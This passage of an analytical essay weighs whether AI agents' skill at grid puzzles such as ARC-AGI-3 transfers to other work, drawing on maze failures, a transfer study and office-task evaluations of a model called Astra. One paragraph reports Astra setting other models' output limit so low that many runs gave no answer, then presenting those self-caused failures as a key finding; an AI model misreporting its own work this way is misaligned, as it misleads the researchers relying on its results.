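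Astra's detailed notes were one of its strengths in ARC-AGI-3, but in MultiNet it apparently had nowhere to keep notes. It may have kept trying to pick up switches because it had lost track of its failed attempts.

The corridor takes at least seven moves, so MultiNet's rule would set a step limit of 21. If the median person took 14 moves, ARC-AGI-3's rule would set a limit of 70. A higher limit would help an agent that was still experimenting, but Astra spent the end of its failed episodes circling through the same cells.

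Astra had some reason to try picking up switches, since an agent in these mazes picks up a key by standing on it. However, Astra made this mistake 63 times. A person who remembered the earlier attempts might make it once or twice, but probably not that many times.

The remaining explanation, that Astra is bad at discovering what unfamiliar objects do, is hard to accept as a general claim given its play in ARC-AGI-3. In the public game s5i5, it worked out which cells rotated and lengthened mechanisms elsewhere on the board, which is much like discovering a switch. It may still be bad at this when it works from pictures or has little memory, and the existing results aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

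An experiment could test whether Astra's main obstacle was forgetting or reading the pictures. Astra could play the 35 switch mazes with pictures or text, and with a short or full history, for 140 episodes across the four versions. If a full history alone let it solve many mazes, forgetting was the main obstacle. If text alone did, the problem was in reading the pictures. If it needed both, testing either change alone would not have revealed the cause. Researchers could also run ARC-AGI-3 with pictures and a three-step memory to see how much of the 99.9% score remains.

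### Uses that a designer put there

In most grid worlds, a designer has planned every important use of every object, so the agent has to find one of a few hidden answers. This is easier than inventing a use that nobody has thought of. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't reflect the open-endedness of the real world.

With ten kinds of object, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to use one on another. If each takes ten actions to test, an agent can try them all in 900 actions. With 3,800 objects, the number described for CreativityBench, there are about 14.4 million pairs, without counting the several parts of each object separately.

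But an agent can't get a high score on ARC-AGI-3 by trying everything. On a level that takes the median person 50 actions, an agent is limited to 250, which is enough to test only 25 of those 90 pairs. Astra usually finished in fewer actions than the median person, so it must have narrowed down the possibilities by reasoning about what it saw, although the small set of possible answers makes the discovery less impressive.

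A designed world can also contain uses that its designers missed. OpenAI's seekers learned to ride on boxes, a use nobody had planned, but only after about 380 million games. The clearest evidence of unplanned discovery therefore comes from agents that learned extremely slowly, and fast discovery has been shown most clearly in games with planned mechanics. A strong case for general ability would need one agent that discovers unplanned uses quickly. BuilderBench, which combines ordinary physics with only a few episodes of practice, comes closer to testing this, but models from early 2026 solved almost none of its hard tasks.

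### From grids to other work

Even if an agent really discovers new uses for objects in a grid world, that might not help it elsewhere. Whether training in a grid improves performance on other tasks is a separate question from whether a high score in a grid predicts good performance on them.

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, in one of four text environments at a time. They then tested it in the other three and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives their ratings of the environments, including how well the model performed in the others after training in each.

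| Training environment | Information in each observation | Planning difficulty | Performance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban (one box) | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | Medium | High | High |

Training on Sokoban prepared the model for laboratory tasks better than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism matters less than how much the agent has to take in and plan.

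With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. But in a direct test of the effect of information, adding irrelevant details to the model's observations during training consistently improved its performance in other environments. Having the model reason step by step also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even though it didn't always improve the model's scores in its training environment.

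In preliminary experiments, the model's scores in unseen environments fell as its scores in the training environment rose, and Liu and colleagues describe their aim as preventing that loss. The improvement they report may therefore mostly mean that training did less damage. The study suggests that grid puzzles are a reasonable training ground, but it is not evidence that a model can discover new uses for objects, because Sokoban's rules already specify what the box is for.

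It is unclear how well scores on these games predict performance on other tasks. On the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scales aren't comparable point for point, and ARC-AGI-3 scores can jump when a model starts to understand the games. Even so, the large gain in the games did not come with a similar gain in computer use.

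Astra's strengths are also uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Some evidence from robotics is encouraging. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five iterations. But this is one demonstration by the model's maker, and a brush is an ordinary tool for painting. In the *A²-VLA* experiments with new tools, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it moved the arm directly.

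Office work is a more demanding test of carry-over. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the criteria on average in October. They explain that this score is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of this work.

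In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their limit on text output so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent in the corridor would make the same kind of mistake if it wedged the box against the wall and concluded that the door was broken. Astra had the general knowledge to avoid this error, but it didn't check whether its own actions had caused the result.

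In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The six included the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which had near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Despite these results, the ability measured by ARC-AGI-3 may still be useful at work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, and Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), a generally sceptical assessment from the day of Astra's release, had predicted this pattern. Marcus was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of unfamiliar games but said the key unknown was how robust this ability is.

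Chollet's account leaves room for such unevenness, since it treats generality as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks. People are also uneven. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. A model can therefore learn quickly in grid games and poorly in research. To find out how closely these abilities are related, researchers would need scores on both kinds of task from many models, including weaker ones, because the best models now score too close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for their differences to mean much.
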